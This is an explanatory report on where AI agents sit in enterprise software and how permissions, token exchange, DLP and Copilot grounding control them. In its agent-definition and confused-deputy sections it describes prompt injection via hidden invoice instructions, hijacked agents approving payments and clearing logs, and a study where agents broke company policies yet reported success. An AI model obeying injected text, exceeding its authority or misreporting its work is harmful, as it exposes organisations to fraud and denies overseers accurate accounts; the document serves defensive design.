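# Where AI agents sit in enterprise software, and the oversight each position requires

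## Enterprise applications and where an AI agent can sit

An organisation runs its daily business on enterprise software, which stores its orders, invoices, payrolls and customer files and enforces many of the rules about who may change them. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system covers finance, purchasing, stock and staff, while a customer relationship management (CRM) system covers sales and service. For decades, the users of these systems were either people at a screen or programs that followed a script. AI agents are a third kind of user. A language model picks the agent's next step, and that step can change a purchase order or close a complaint.

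An agent can enter the software at several points. The point of entry affects whose permissions the agent uses, which rules apply to its work, where a person can stop it and what the records show afterwards. People disagree about whether the point of entry should also determine how much oversight the agent needs.

### The parts of a business application

A company might use a purchasing application to record and pay its suppliers' invoices. A clerk signs in, opens a form, enters a supplier and an amount, and presses a button.

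The sign-in system establishes who the clerk is, usually from a password and a second proof such as a code on a phone. It then sends the application a token with the clerk's identity. Most large organisations run one sign-in system for all their applications. The sign-in system controls who gets in, but each application largely controls what that person may do there.

The screen is the form the clerk fills in. It greys out buttons the clerk isn't allowed to press, marks an empty field in red, and warns that an invoice with the same number arrived last week. These features help the clerk more than they protect the system, because they work only on someone who is looking at the form.

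Business rules run behind the screen. They are checks coded into the application, such as a spending limit, a required field, or a comparison of the invoice with the order and the delivery note. They usually include segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may both start and approve a sensitive transaction. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also release the payment, so fraud would require two people.

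Other programs use the application programming interface (API). They send a structured request, such as "create an invoice for this supplier, 900 euros", and get back a result or an error. A well-built API checks the caller's permissions and applies the same business rules as the form. Some APIs enforce less. Bulk-import interfaces, for instance, often let an administrator switch rules off so that a million old records can load overnight.

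The database stores the result. It is normally the system of record, which holds the authoritative version of the invoice. Its checks are more basic: an amount must be a number, the supplier must exist, and no two invoices may share a key. Databases also have accounts and permissions, but an application commonly connects through one shared account for all its users. The database then applies the same permissions to the clerk and the manager.

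The log comes last. The application's log typically shows who changed which field, and the old and new values. A database can also keep its own log of commands and the account that ran them.

| Point of entry | Checks that still apply | What the entrant skips |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Sign-in, form warnings, business rules, database checks, application log | Nothing |
| API | The caller's identity and permissions, database checks, usually the business rules and the application log | Form warnings, confirmation prompts, and the moment at which a person looks at the figures |
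| Database | The database account's permissions, data types and keys, the database log if someone has switched it on | The form, the spending limits, segregation of duties, the application's log, often the name of the person behind the change |

The last row describes the common case. Some organisations write rules into the database itself, which narrows the gap.

Enterprise software does not enforce a policy that nobody has coded into it, whichever way an agent gets in. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a test in which an agent ran a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used ERP system, by writing and executing its own scripts. The company's policies were in the agent's instructions. Odoo's built-in rules rejected malformed requests but did not stop the agent from breaking a policy. When told to buy only from American vendors, the agent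 kept those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the vendor records had a country field. When told that days off had to be consecutive, it scheduled scattered ones. It almost always reported success. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Odoo would accept the same violations from any model or from a human clerk.

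### What makes software an agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. The model alone can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The prompt lists the available tools and how to call them. The model writes a call with its parameters. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords and keys, executes the call and can return the result to the model. In an agent, this cycle can repeat many times, until the model judges the task complete.

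ELCA's *Where AI Agents Fit in the Enterprise Platform and Data Landscape* describes an example of the loop in a business setting, starting with a customer's request. The agent first gathers customer data from the CRM system, the order status from the ERP system and relevant passages from a knowledge base. It then plans and selects an action, such as updating a record. ELCA recommends placing a control point before anything executes, to check the agent's permissions, log the action, and either let the case proceed or pass it to a person.

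A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to a person. Fixed automation acts, but it follows steps someone set in advance. For example, when an invoice arrives, it copies the total and sends the invoice to the manager if the total exceeds 5,000 euros. An agent decides the steps as it works. This is useful for complicated complaints, which each need different handling, but much less useful for a routine that never varies. ELCA advises leaving stable, well-defined processes to structured workflows, which are easier to test and audit.

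Scripted bots and agents also fail differently. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) gives brittleness as the main risk of scripted bots, which break when a screen changes. For agents, it lists invented facts, misuse of tools, overreach and prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user, because a model may fail to separate instructions from data. For example, an agent that copies the total from an invoice also reads any instructions hidden below it, which a script would ignore.

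Definitions of an agent differ. Weber calls any prompt-and-response component an agent, with or without tools, and notes that others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, is much stricter. To be included, a system had to show autonomy, pursue complex goals, change its environment and cope with loosely specified tasks. In practice, that meant making at least three tool calls on its own and being able to write to a computer as well as read from it. deVadoss adds organisational conditions, including an owner, an identity, a trace of what the agent did and a path for escalation. A tool that summarises documents is an agent by Weber's definition but not by the Index's, so a survey's count of the agents companies have depends on the definition used.

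### Four placements

An agent's placement is the point in an organisation's software at which it reads information and takes effect. There are four main ones.

- An adjacent assistant stands beside an application and answers, drafts or suggests for a signed-in person. A service employee asks it for a summary of a customer's complaints and a draft reply, then edits the reply and sends it.
- A workflow-bound agent runs as one or more steps of a defined business process inside an application. An expense claim comes in, the agent reads the receipt and assigns a category, and the process moves the claim on to a manager.
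- A data-layer agent queries or changes databases and data platforms without going through the application above them. A sales director asks which regions lost customers in spring, and the agent writes the query and runs it on the company's data warehouse.
- A cross-system agent reads from and acts in several applications during one task. A new employee is about to start, and the agent updates the personnel file, orders a laptop and opens a network account, each in a different system.

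Few products fit only one of these positions. The procurement module of Joule, the assistant of the German software company SAP, looks like an adjacent assistant. But according to the documentation that Weber examined, it also creates purchase requisitions and changes purchase orders without the user opening the relevant applications. Chat windows also increasingly start agents that plan and act in the background. Weber proposes classifying such nested products by the part the user faces and noting the rest as a property of the components. This works for a catalogue but can mislead when deciding on oversight, because the user may face a chat window while the product changes a payroll database. Classifying each function separately is safer, and SAP's documentation makes this feasible for Joule by describing its capabilities one by one, each with its own set of APIs.

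A product's name is a limited guide to how it works. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, criticizes "agentwashing", or calling an assistant an agent. In Weber's survey of 22 systems, however, vendors fairly consistently used "copilot" for a tool that operates a host application one step at a time and lets the user keep or undo each result. The move to the label "agent" accompanied a real change, to plans of several steps where the user sees only the outcome. Research prototypes used the labels less consistently. For example, one agricultural "copilot" in the sample shows its user only the final result.

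Weber coded the systems alone, largely from vendors' own descriptions, and chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common mislabelling is. Even from an accurate label of this sort, a buyer can learn only who controls the execution, not where the agent enters. Microsoft Copilot Studio has "copilot" in its name, but Staufer and colleagues classify it as an enterprise workflow agent. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has added an agent mode and kept its name.

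### Other ways of dividing the field

Consultants, vendors and researchers have drawn up several maps of their own, and they sort by different things.

Huron's *A practical guide to agentic AI and agent orchestration* comes closest to the four placements. The consultancy distinguishes application-bound agents, which run inside a suite such as Workday or Oracle; agents that serve a single application but run outside it; and cross-application agents. These classes depend on where the agent runs and how many systems it serves, which is not quite the same as where it enters a system. An externally hosted payroll agent that calls the payroll system's API may be subject to the same business rules as one the vendor built in, but the same agent with a database password would bypass nearly all of them. Huron has no separate class for agents with direct database access. It does note that the boundaries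 between its classes are blurring, as platforms that began with agents for their own environment start to coordinate work elsewhere. ServiceNow, which companies use for IT requests among other things, already does both.

The architecture guide from Salesforce, the largest CRM vendor, sorts enterprise software by technical function. It starts with five layers familiar to IT departments: infrastructure, data, integration, application and experience (the screens). Security and IT operations run across all five. The guide then adds four layers, for running agents, sharing definitions of business terms, managing AI models and coordinating long processes. It is a vendor's view of what companies will need over three to five years, and it helps show where the technical components go. But it puts every agent in the same agentic layer, whether the agent works through an application's services or with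 tools from the data layer, and the checks in the table above depend mainly on that difference.

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) organizes its ten levels by responsibility. One level covers what the business wants and who is accountable, the next contains the interfaces that people and programs use, and a third establishes the identity and authority behind each request and audits access. These levels help identify which team has to build a control, but they don't show where the agent sits.

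Gartner's scheme is a timetable with five stages. Assistants in every application come first, then agents for specific tasks, then agents that collaborate within one application, then networks of agents across applications, and finally agents that ordinary office workers create as they need them. In practice a company can be at several stages at once, with an assistant in its e-mail and a cross-system agent in its personnel department, although the order suggests that organisations leave one stage for the next. Staufer and colleagues sort agents by interface, and count 12 chat applications, 5 browser-based agents and 13 enterprise workflow agents.

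deVadoss grades agents by how much they may do. The scale runs from observing, through drafting and preparing an action for approval, to executing low-risk actions and finally high-impact ones. This cuts across placement altogether. A data-layer agent may do no more than read, and a workflow-bound agent may pay invoices. The two descriptions are best used together.

### How common agents are in business applications

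The most useful measurements of agent adoption come from surveys, which differ in what they count. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those at organisations with annual revenue of a billion dollars or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure was 22%, practically unchanged. McKinsey defined agents as systems that plan and execute several steps of a workflow by themselves, which is close to the definition above.

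Chatbots remain the most widely scaled tool. About 47% of respondents reported scaling them across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents. The share scaling agents is much lower within any single function: 12% of all respondents reported doing so in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* comes closest to measuring how many agents sit inside business applications, which the evidence above does not cover. It surveyed 1,050 IT managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in October and November 2025. On average, they said 34% of their existing agents were embedded in enterprise platforms, 36% were prebuilt agents from online software vendors and 30% were built in-house. So about 70% came from suppliers, who will have made many of the decisions about placement.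 The average organisation had 12 agents, half of which worked in isolation from the others.

In the same survey, 83% of organisations reported that most or all of their teams have adopted agents, which is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 40% for large companies. The definition of an agent must explain part of the gap, since Salesforce's examples include tools that schedule meetings and send follow-ups. Salesforce also sells agents and the software that connects them, and it surveyed only IT managers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) shows how much such choices can change estimates even for AI in general. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample were paying for AI in September 2026, while the US Census Bureau's representative survey put use at 19.8% for the period ending 3 May. Averaging the two figures would not give a meaningful estimate, because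 Ramp counts payments by its own customers and the Census Bureau measures recent use across the whole economy.

The most widely cited forecast is Gartner's prediction that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. The McKinsey and Salesforce surveys can't confirm or refute it because they covered organisations and their agents, not applications. A company could have agents in 40% of its applications and use none of them. Gartner also expects a third of agent deployments to combine agents with different skills by 2027, and networks of agents to work across applications by 2028.

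## Whose permissions the agent uses

When a clerk presses a button in the purchasing application, the application checks what that clerk is allowed to do. A request from an agent involves two identities, the person who asked for the work and the agent, so the organisation has to decide whose permissions apply. Under delegated authority, the agent may act for a named person, but only within that person's permissions. With an agent account, the agent runs under an identity that has its own permissions, regardless of who asked for the work.

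### Effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are what it can in fact do once every limit on it applies. A permission here means an operation on a record, such as reading a particular invoice. U is the set of permissions held by the user who makes the request. A is the agent's ceiling, the most that an administrator lets it do for anyone. T is the set of permissions that the current task calls for. Under delegated authority, the agent can do only what lies in all three sets:

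effective permissions = U ∩ A ∩ T

Under an agent account, the requester's rights drop out:

effective permissions = A

For example, Nora is a purchasing clerk who used to work in the personnel department, and nobody removed her access to the bonus list when she moved. She asks an agent to summarise an invoice from a supplier called Alder. The table shows who may read what.

| Record | Nora (U) | Agent's ceiling (A) | Task (T) | Delegated authority | Agent account |
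|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch invoice | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cedar contract | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bonus list | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Under delegated authority, the agent can read only the Alder invoice. Even without a task limit, it couldn't read the Cedar contract, because Nora has no right to it, or the bonus list, because the administrator left it out of the agent's ceiling. Only the task limit protects the Birch invoice. Without that limit, an instruction hidden in the Alder invoice could make the agent look up Birch's prices, and the agent would pass every check on both Nora's rights and its own.

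Under an agent account, Nora can ask for the Cedar contract and get it. Any requester can get anything in A that lies outside U, unless another check blocks it. The organisation can restrict who uses the agent, but anyone it admits can reach all of A.

Some products explicitly use part of the formula. Microsoft's documentation for Business Central, its ERP system for smaller companies, says an agent's task runs with the intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions, omitting T. In its example, the agent can read and modify customer records because both it and the user have permission to. It can't delete them, which only the user may do, or read stock items, which only the agent may do. The feature is still in preview. If the agent asks for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever responds, so a clerk's task could gain a finance director's rights halfway through, presumably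 still limited by the agent's own permissions.

### Token exchange, step by step

An application needs evidence of both identities to apply such a rule. If the agent presented Nora's own token, the token would identify only Nora. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues set out a better method in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard. It extends OAuth, the widely used standard that lets a program act for a person without learning their password. The authorization server is the part of the sign-in system that issues the tokens.

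1. Nora signs in and receives a token that names her as its subject and has an expiry time. It can also contain an entry called "may_act", which names the agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent sends the authorization server Nora's token along with a token for its own identity. It specifies the system it wants to call and the scope it needs, such as reading invoices.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the organisation's policy. It can refuse the request or grant a narrower scope, in which case it must tell the agent what it granted.
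4. The server issues a new token. Nora is still the subject, the agent appears as the actor, and the purchasing application is the only destination. The examples in the standard include a token that lasts 60 seconds and others that last an hour.
5. The agent presents the new token to the purchasing application. The application should check that the token is genuine, current and addressed to it, and then decide whether the subject, the actor and the scope permit this request.

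The purchasing application typically gets U from its own records of what Nora may do. A comes from the server's policy or from the application's settings for that agent, and the scope stands in for T. The standard makes this combination possible but doesn't require it, so a server that granted every scope an agent asked for would still comply.

The agent's own token is optional. Without it, the application cannot tell the agent from Nora, which the standard calls impersonation. A scope and an expiry time can still limit the token. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that unmodified OAuth pushes organisations to either replay the user's token or give agents broad, permanent keys, both of which destroy accountability. A token with separate entries for the user and the agent avoids this.

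The exchange does not cancel Nora's original token or tie the new one to it. If the sign-in system revokes her token five minutes later, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the organisation has built a way to pass the revocation on. This is a good reason to keep the agent's token short-lived.

When one agent hands work to another, the exchange can repeat, and the new token can list the earlier actors. The receiving application must treat that list as history and base its decision only on the subject, the current actor and the token's other main entries. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow its scope. Each handover can reduce the scope, but the token doesn't require this.

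### The task limit

T is the hardest of the three limits to enforce. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope can permit an agent to make transfers but can't restrict it to transferring $100 to Bob. A proposed extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify the amount and the recipient, but each call then needs its own permission, so the user has to confirm every step again. In Nora's case, a scope for reading invoices would cover Birch's invoices as well as Alder's.

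A limit can also get lost between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service will accept the credential and deliver the message. To prevent this, the organisation has to build the missing limits into the mail service's checks or into a component that inspects the request before it arrives there.

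An agent chooses its route as it goes, so it is also often unclear at the start which permissions a task requires. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task can be done without that plan. They suggest that the agent first explore within narrow bounds, then look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and ask a person for more only if there is none. What the agent reads may inform its choices but shouldn't widen its authority. For instance, a trusted directory can supply Alice's address, but a document that asks for a copy to be sent to Bob can't make Bob a permitted recipient.

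This is a research proposal that ordinary business software does not yet implement. The commercial products below mostly combine the user's rights with a fixed ceiling for the agent, so the ceiling has to provide much of the restriction that T would. An agent built only to summarise invoices has less need for a task limit than one that handles everything in the purchasing department.

### What the main products do

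Salesforce uses both arrangements, mostly for different audiences. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*, an agent that helps staff works under the login of the person it is helping. A manager and an employee can therefore ask the same agent the same question and see different records. Service agents, which answer customers, often have no such login to use, because members of the public have no user account in the company's CRM system. These agents run as an assigned user instead. Salesforce's *org create agent-user* documents the command that creates this user, which has its own profile and permission sets but no password, so nobody can sign in as the agent.

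A service agent has the same maximum permissions for every customer who writes to it, so a separate control has to stop one customer from changing another's account. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* leaves this to the company's administrators. They should separate public actions, such as explaining a company policy, from private ones, such as updating account details, and require customers to prove their identity before the agent takes any private action.

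An agent that runs under an employee's login can still exceed that employee's rights. Agents act through code and automated flows, and Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) warns that some of these run in a system mode that bypasses the rules on who may see which records. Obsidian, which sells security software, overstates its case by writing as if every Salesforce agent had its own account, contrary to Salesforce's description of employee agents. But the warning applies whether an agent uses its own account or an employee's, so an administrator has to check how each action runs as well as whose login the agent uses.

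Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, separates two modes for agents. In an example from Workday's *Setup Considerations*, an employee uses an agent in "delegate" mode to ask for next Monday off. Workday exchanges the employee's token for a delegated one and checks both the employee's permissions and the skills the agent may use. A scheduled job that evaluates a dataset runs in "ambient" mode, where only the agent's permissions count. An agent that does both needs two accounts. The account for delegate mode identifies the agent, but the employee's limits still apply. Delegated tokens last up to 60 minutes for Workday's own agents and 4 hours for other suppliers' agents, and customers can't currently shorten the 4-hour period.

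According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, agents use delegation by default. An agent runs as a "dynamic user" with the roles of whoever started it, and administrators can narrow those roles further. An agent can instead run as an "AI user" with fixed roles, which lets it complete tasks that need higher privileges than the requester has, such as a routine repair that only the IT department has the rights to carry out. But an agent's access list governs only who may start it. When that agent calls another, ServiceNow checks the call against the first agent's running identity. If the first agent runs as an AI user, the original requester's rights no longer count.

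Microsoft manages agent identities in Entra, its sign-in system. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no password or key of its own. It gets its tokens through a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for all agents of one kind. An administrator can disable all the agents of that kind together. An autonomous agent receives a token with itself as the subject. An agent working for a signed-in person receives one with the person as the subject and the agent as the actor.

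Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes an exchange much like the five steps above, but with a different type of OAuth request. Entra checks that the user's token was meant for the agent's blueprint and that the agent's token comes from the same blueprint. The agent can't itself ask the user for consent, so an administrator has to approve the permissions on the blueprint beforehand. As a third option, Microsoft offers an additional user account for an agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a team. This account can't have a password or hold privileged administrator roles. In all three cases, the receiving application largely controls what the caller may do, as it does for human users.

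### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. An agent can become one whenever its account has more permissions than the user it is acting for.

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper illustrates the problem with an invented scenario about a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews this access only when the agent is first deployed. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments without setting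 off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Several controls failed here. The agent had more access than its work required, nobody reviewed that access later, and the systems it used checked its identity but not which user it was acting for. In terms of the formula, they checked whether a payment was in A but not whether it was in U.

The same guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has write access across the company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. Delegated authority would have prevented the deletion, because the employee had no permission to clear those logs.

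Delegation would help less in the procurement scenario. If the agent were working for a purchasing director, the attacker could use any rights the director and the agent shared, which might include approving payments. Prompt injection through an invoice carries the same risk, because a sender with no rights in the company's systems may be able to steer an agent that has Nora's. Delegation reliably stops requesters from using the agent's extra privileges, but protection from outsiders who influence the agent depends more on a low ceiling and a tight task limit.

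The six agencies recommend giving agents only the access each task requires and, for now, using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Most companies that buy a procurement agent will find the second recommendation hard to follow.

### Checking again when the action runs

Suppose Nora asks the agent on Monday to release a payment on Thursday, but on Wednesday she moves to another department and loses the authority to release payments. If the agent checked her permissions only on Monday, it will still release the payment.

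The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about stale permissions. In their example, a customer-support agent includes a scheduling component from an outside supplier, and the component receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on stored permission decisions, so it can still call sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service verify identity and permission for every request, and that agents receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them.

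A valid token is not enough for that check because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, the permission may have been withdrawn or used up since the token was issued. In their example, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. A single agent can make the same mistake by repeating an order after a timeout when the first order had gone through.

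Ordinary transaction software deals with this by reserving the item before buying it and giving every attempt at the same order the same identifier, so the seller can recognise a repeat. These techniques work less well with agents because, after a timeout, an agent may reword the order, split it in two or switch to another tool, and the identifiers may no longer match.

Withdrawing a permission can stop the agent from reading more data, but the agent may already hold copies of what it read. Once the agent has submitted an order, only the system that received it can still cancel it, and information that has reached an outside recipient cannot be recalled. The check therefore has to come immediately before the action takes effect.

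### When the owner leaves

When someone leaves the organisation, an agent working under their delegated authority should stop once the sign-in system disables their account and the remaining tokens expire. This is safe, but it can be inconvenient if the department relied on a weekly report that ran in that person's name. An agent with its own account tends to keep running after its builder leaves. Obsidian describes the typical case, in which a sales manager builds an agent, changes jobs and leaves it running under an account that nobody connects with an owner.

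Microsoft gives each agent identity a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it, while owners look after its technical configuration. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager, but Microsoft also presents the transfer as a task that an administrator has to include in a workflow for departing staff. Organisations that use Entra should test the transfer before relying on it.

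Transferring an agent also leaves its permissions unchanged, and the manager who inherits it may not know what it does. Obsidian recommends flagging an agent for review within 24 hours of its owner's account being disabled, and quarantining any agent without an owner. The six agencies suggest that organisations keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that are not listed. This would also catch agents that never had an owner.

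### The trade-off

Delegated authority suits work that a person asks for and waits for, and it is the usual choice for assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. It prevents people from using an agent to get around their own access limits. But the agent also inherits any excess access the person has. Nora's forgotten right to the bonus list did no harm because both the agent's ceiling and the task limit excluded the list. In a product without a task limit, only the ceiling would have blocked access. Glean, which sells enterprise search and agents, gives the similar example of an executive whose agent gets all of the executive's access when the task needs only a small part of it. People accumulate such rights over a career and never use most of them, but an agent handling a single request can search everything it can reach.

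Delegation also normally needs the person to be present, or at least to have signed in recently. Glean notes that scheduled agents can fail silently when a person's token expires. But the token exchange standard lets a server issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new tokens while the person is away. *AI Identity* describes another method, in which the sign-in system sends a consent request to the person's phone, so the person only has to be reachable. A refresh token is more convenient, but it lets the agent use someone's rights when that person isn't paying attention.

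An agent with its own account can work unattended, and its permissions can be much narrower than any employee's. Its actions also appear under its own name, which makes attribution clearer than when the agent impersonates an employee. A delegated token that names both the person and the agent provides at least as much information, if the application records both. The agent's name alone doesn't show who requested the work, so the organisation has to log that separately.

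Organisations can use different arrangements for different tasks. An agent can run under its own account and still check the requester's rights before it answers, which restores U ∩ A for that request. Workday's separate accounts let one agent act for employees during the day and process data on its own at night, with different permissions for each. The riskiest choice is a single account with enough access for every task the agent might perform, and it is also the easiest to set up.

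## Assistants beside an application

An adjacent assistant finds, summarises and drafts, and a person acts on the result. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and its own chat window, is one of the most widely used. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, reports more than 30 million paid licences, or about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's installed base. Copilot uses delegated authority, which limits what it can read but doesn't determine which files it should show or whether its answers are right.

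### One request through Copilot

Suppose Nora, the purchasing clerk, gets an e-mail from Alder about a late payment. She asks Copilot to draft a reply based on the payment terms the two companies agreed. According to Microsoft, Copilot follows the organisation's existing sign-in rules, such as requiring a second proof of identity or an approved device.

The language model knows nothing about Alder, so Copilot first looks for relevant material, a step called grounding. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to an organisation's e-mails, files, chats and calendars. Part of the search matches keywords. The rest uses a semantic index, which Microsoft builds automatically and customers can't switch off. The index represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A common way to compare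 the vector q of a question with the vector d of a document is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the meanings are close and around 0 when they are unrelated. A search for "payment terms" can therefore find a memo headed "When we settle supplier invoices", although the two phrases share no words.

The index covers text files across the organisation's SharePoint sites, where companies keep shared documents. Each user also has an index of their own mailbox and files. Copilot leaves out anything Nora has no right to view, so the Cedar contract can't turn up, however well it matches.

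Copilot adds the passages it found to Nora's request and sends the combined text to the model. The permission check has to come before this step, because the model can repeat anything in the text it receives. After the model answers, Copilot consults Graph and the index again for final processing. It then returns the answer to Outlook, along with any command the application needs.

Nora corrects a date in the draft, deletes a sentence and presses Send. Outlook handles the message like any other she writes. Copilot stores the exchange in her chat history. She can delete that history, but administrators can set retention rules for the data.

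### Files that people can open but shouldn't see

The permission filter checks only whether Nora may open a file, not whether she still needs that access or whether the file is relevant to Alder.

This mattered less when files were hard to find. According to Redmond, when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, its customers' files had piled up for years, nobody managed the permissions, and security depended on obscurity. An employee with forgotten access to the bonus list probably didn't know the list existed, and finding it took the right folder or keyword. With Copilot, Nora could ask what purchasing managers earn and get an answer from a spreadsheet called "Remuneration review" on a personnel site she never lost access to. A broad question about next year's purchasing budget could bring up the same file even if she wasn't looking for it.

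How a company shares its files affects how easily Copilot finds them. According to Microsoft, a link that works for everyone in the organisation does not put the file in the organisation-wide index. The file enters a person's own index only after that person opens the link. Files on a site open to the whole company are more exposed, because they are in the organisation-wide index and every employee has permission to see them. Administrators looking for exposed files should therefore start with sites and large groups.

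It is hard to say how much the typical company overshares. Redmond gives a specialist's judgement, not a count of exposed files. Counts from vendors of clean-up tools need some caution, since larger numbers help sell the tools. An organisation can get its own rough figure by signing in to a test account with an ordinary employee's rights, asking Copilot a few dozen questions about pay, dismissals, legal disputes and planned acquisitions, and counting the answers that draw on a file the employee shouldn't see. Unlike a list of permissions, this test shows what people would actually find.

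The filter also checks only the permissions of the person who asks, not those of the people who will receive the result. Nora may be allowed to read an internal note that says the company would accept a 5% price rise from Alder. If Copilot includes this in the draft and she sends it without noticing, Alder learns the company's negotiating limit, even though every permission check worked.

A file can also be out of date even when only the right people can open it. An old price list may match a question just as well as the current one. Microsoft (2026) now lets administrators name up to 100 SharePoint sites as authoritative, which raises their ranking in Copilot Search. This should make answers more accurate, but it does not hide outdated files.

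Removing the excess rights is the thorough fix for oversharing, but it can take a large organisation a long time. In the meantime, administrators can exclude a SharePoint site from search. The site then also disappears from ordinary search results, even for people who need it, and Microsoft advises considering this only for sensitive data such as payroll. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot and is available to every organisation with Copilot licences. Both measures make the bonus list obscure again, which is useful, but Nora can still open it if she has its address, so they don't replace correct permissions.

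### Labels and data loss prevention

Copilot can apply a second limit based on how sensitive the content is. A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" on a file or an e-mail. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules determine what services may do with sensitive items. In the formula from the previous section, the permission filter supplies U, the user's rights, while labels and DLP rules lower A, the agent's ceiling. As a result, Nora can sometimes read a document that Copilot may not process for her.

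A label can apply encryption that restricts what each person may do with a document, and Microsoft says Copilot honours those restrictions. A DLP rule can also exclude every item with a particular label from Copilot's processing. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested such a rule with a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious Project Bunny. When the tester asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The rule protected the text, but Copilot still revealed that the message existed, which could be sensitive in itself if the project were a secret takeover.

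These rules still have several gaps, though Microsoft has been closing some of them:

- Label-based rules did not originally cover Office files in every location. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, starting in mid-April.
- A rule based on labels can't protect a document that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control for January 2027 to keep such items out of answers from Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out tasks. It would apply only to items already classified as sensitive.
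- New rules can take effect slowly. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, describes long waits while testing new options, including one that stops Copilot from using e-mail from outside the organisation. That option could also reduce exposure to prompt injection, but an administrator who switches it on during an attack may have to wait for it to work.

Labels can also follow information into new documents. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, asked Copilot to turn a highly confidential conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report automatically received the "Highly Confidential" label. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among the data used. The rule is cautious, because even a harmless summary gets the strictest label of its sources. It doesn't limit what Copilot may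 read, which DLP must still control.

### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

This second limit failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised e-mails labelled as confidential despite DLP rules meant to exclude them. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft acknowledged it in service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. It expected to finish by its next update, scheduled for 24 February.

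Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when they had confidential labels. Other folders appear to have been unaffected. But Turner notes in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Copilot could potentially read whole threads in those two folders, including messages from other people. The support site for the National Health Service (NHS) in England also carried the notice. The NHS told the BBC that the processed e-mails remained with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*.

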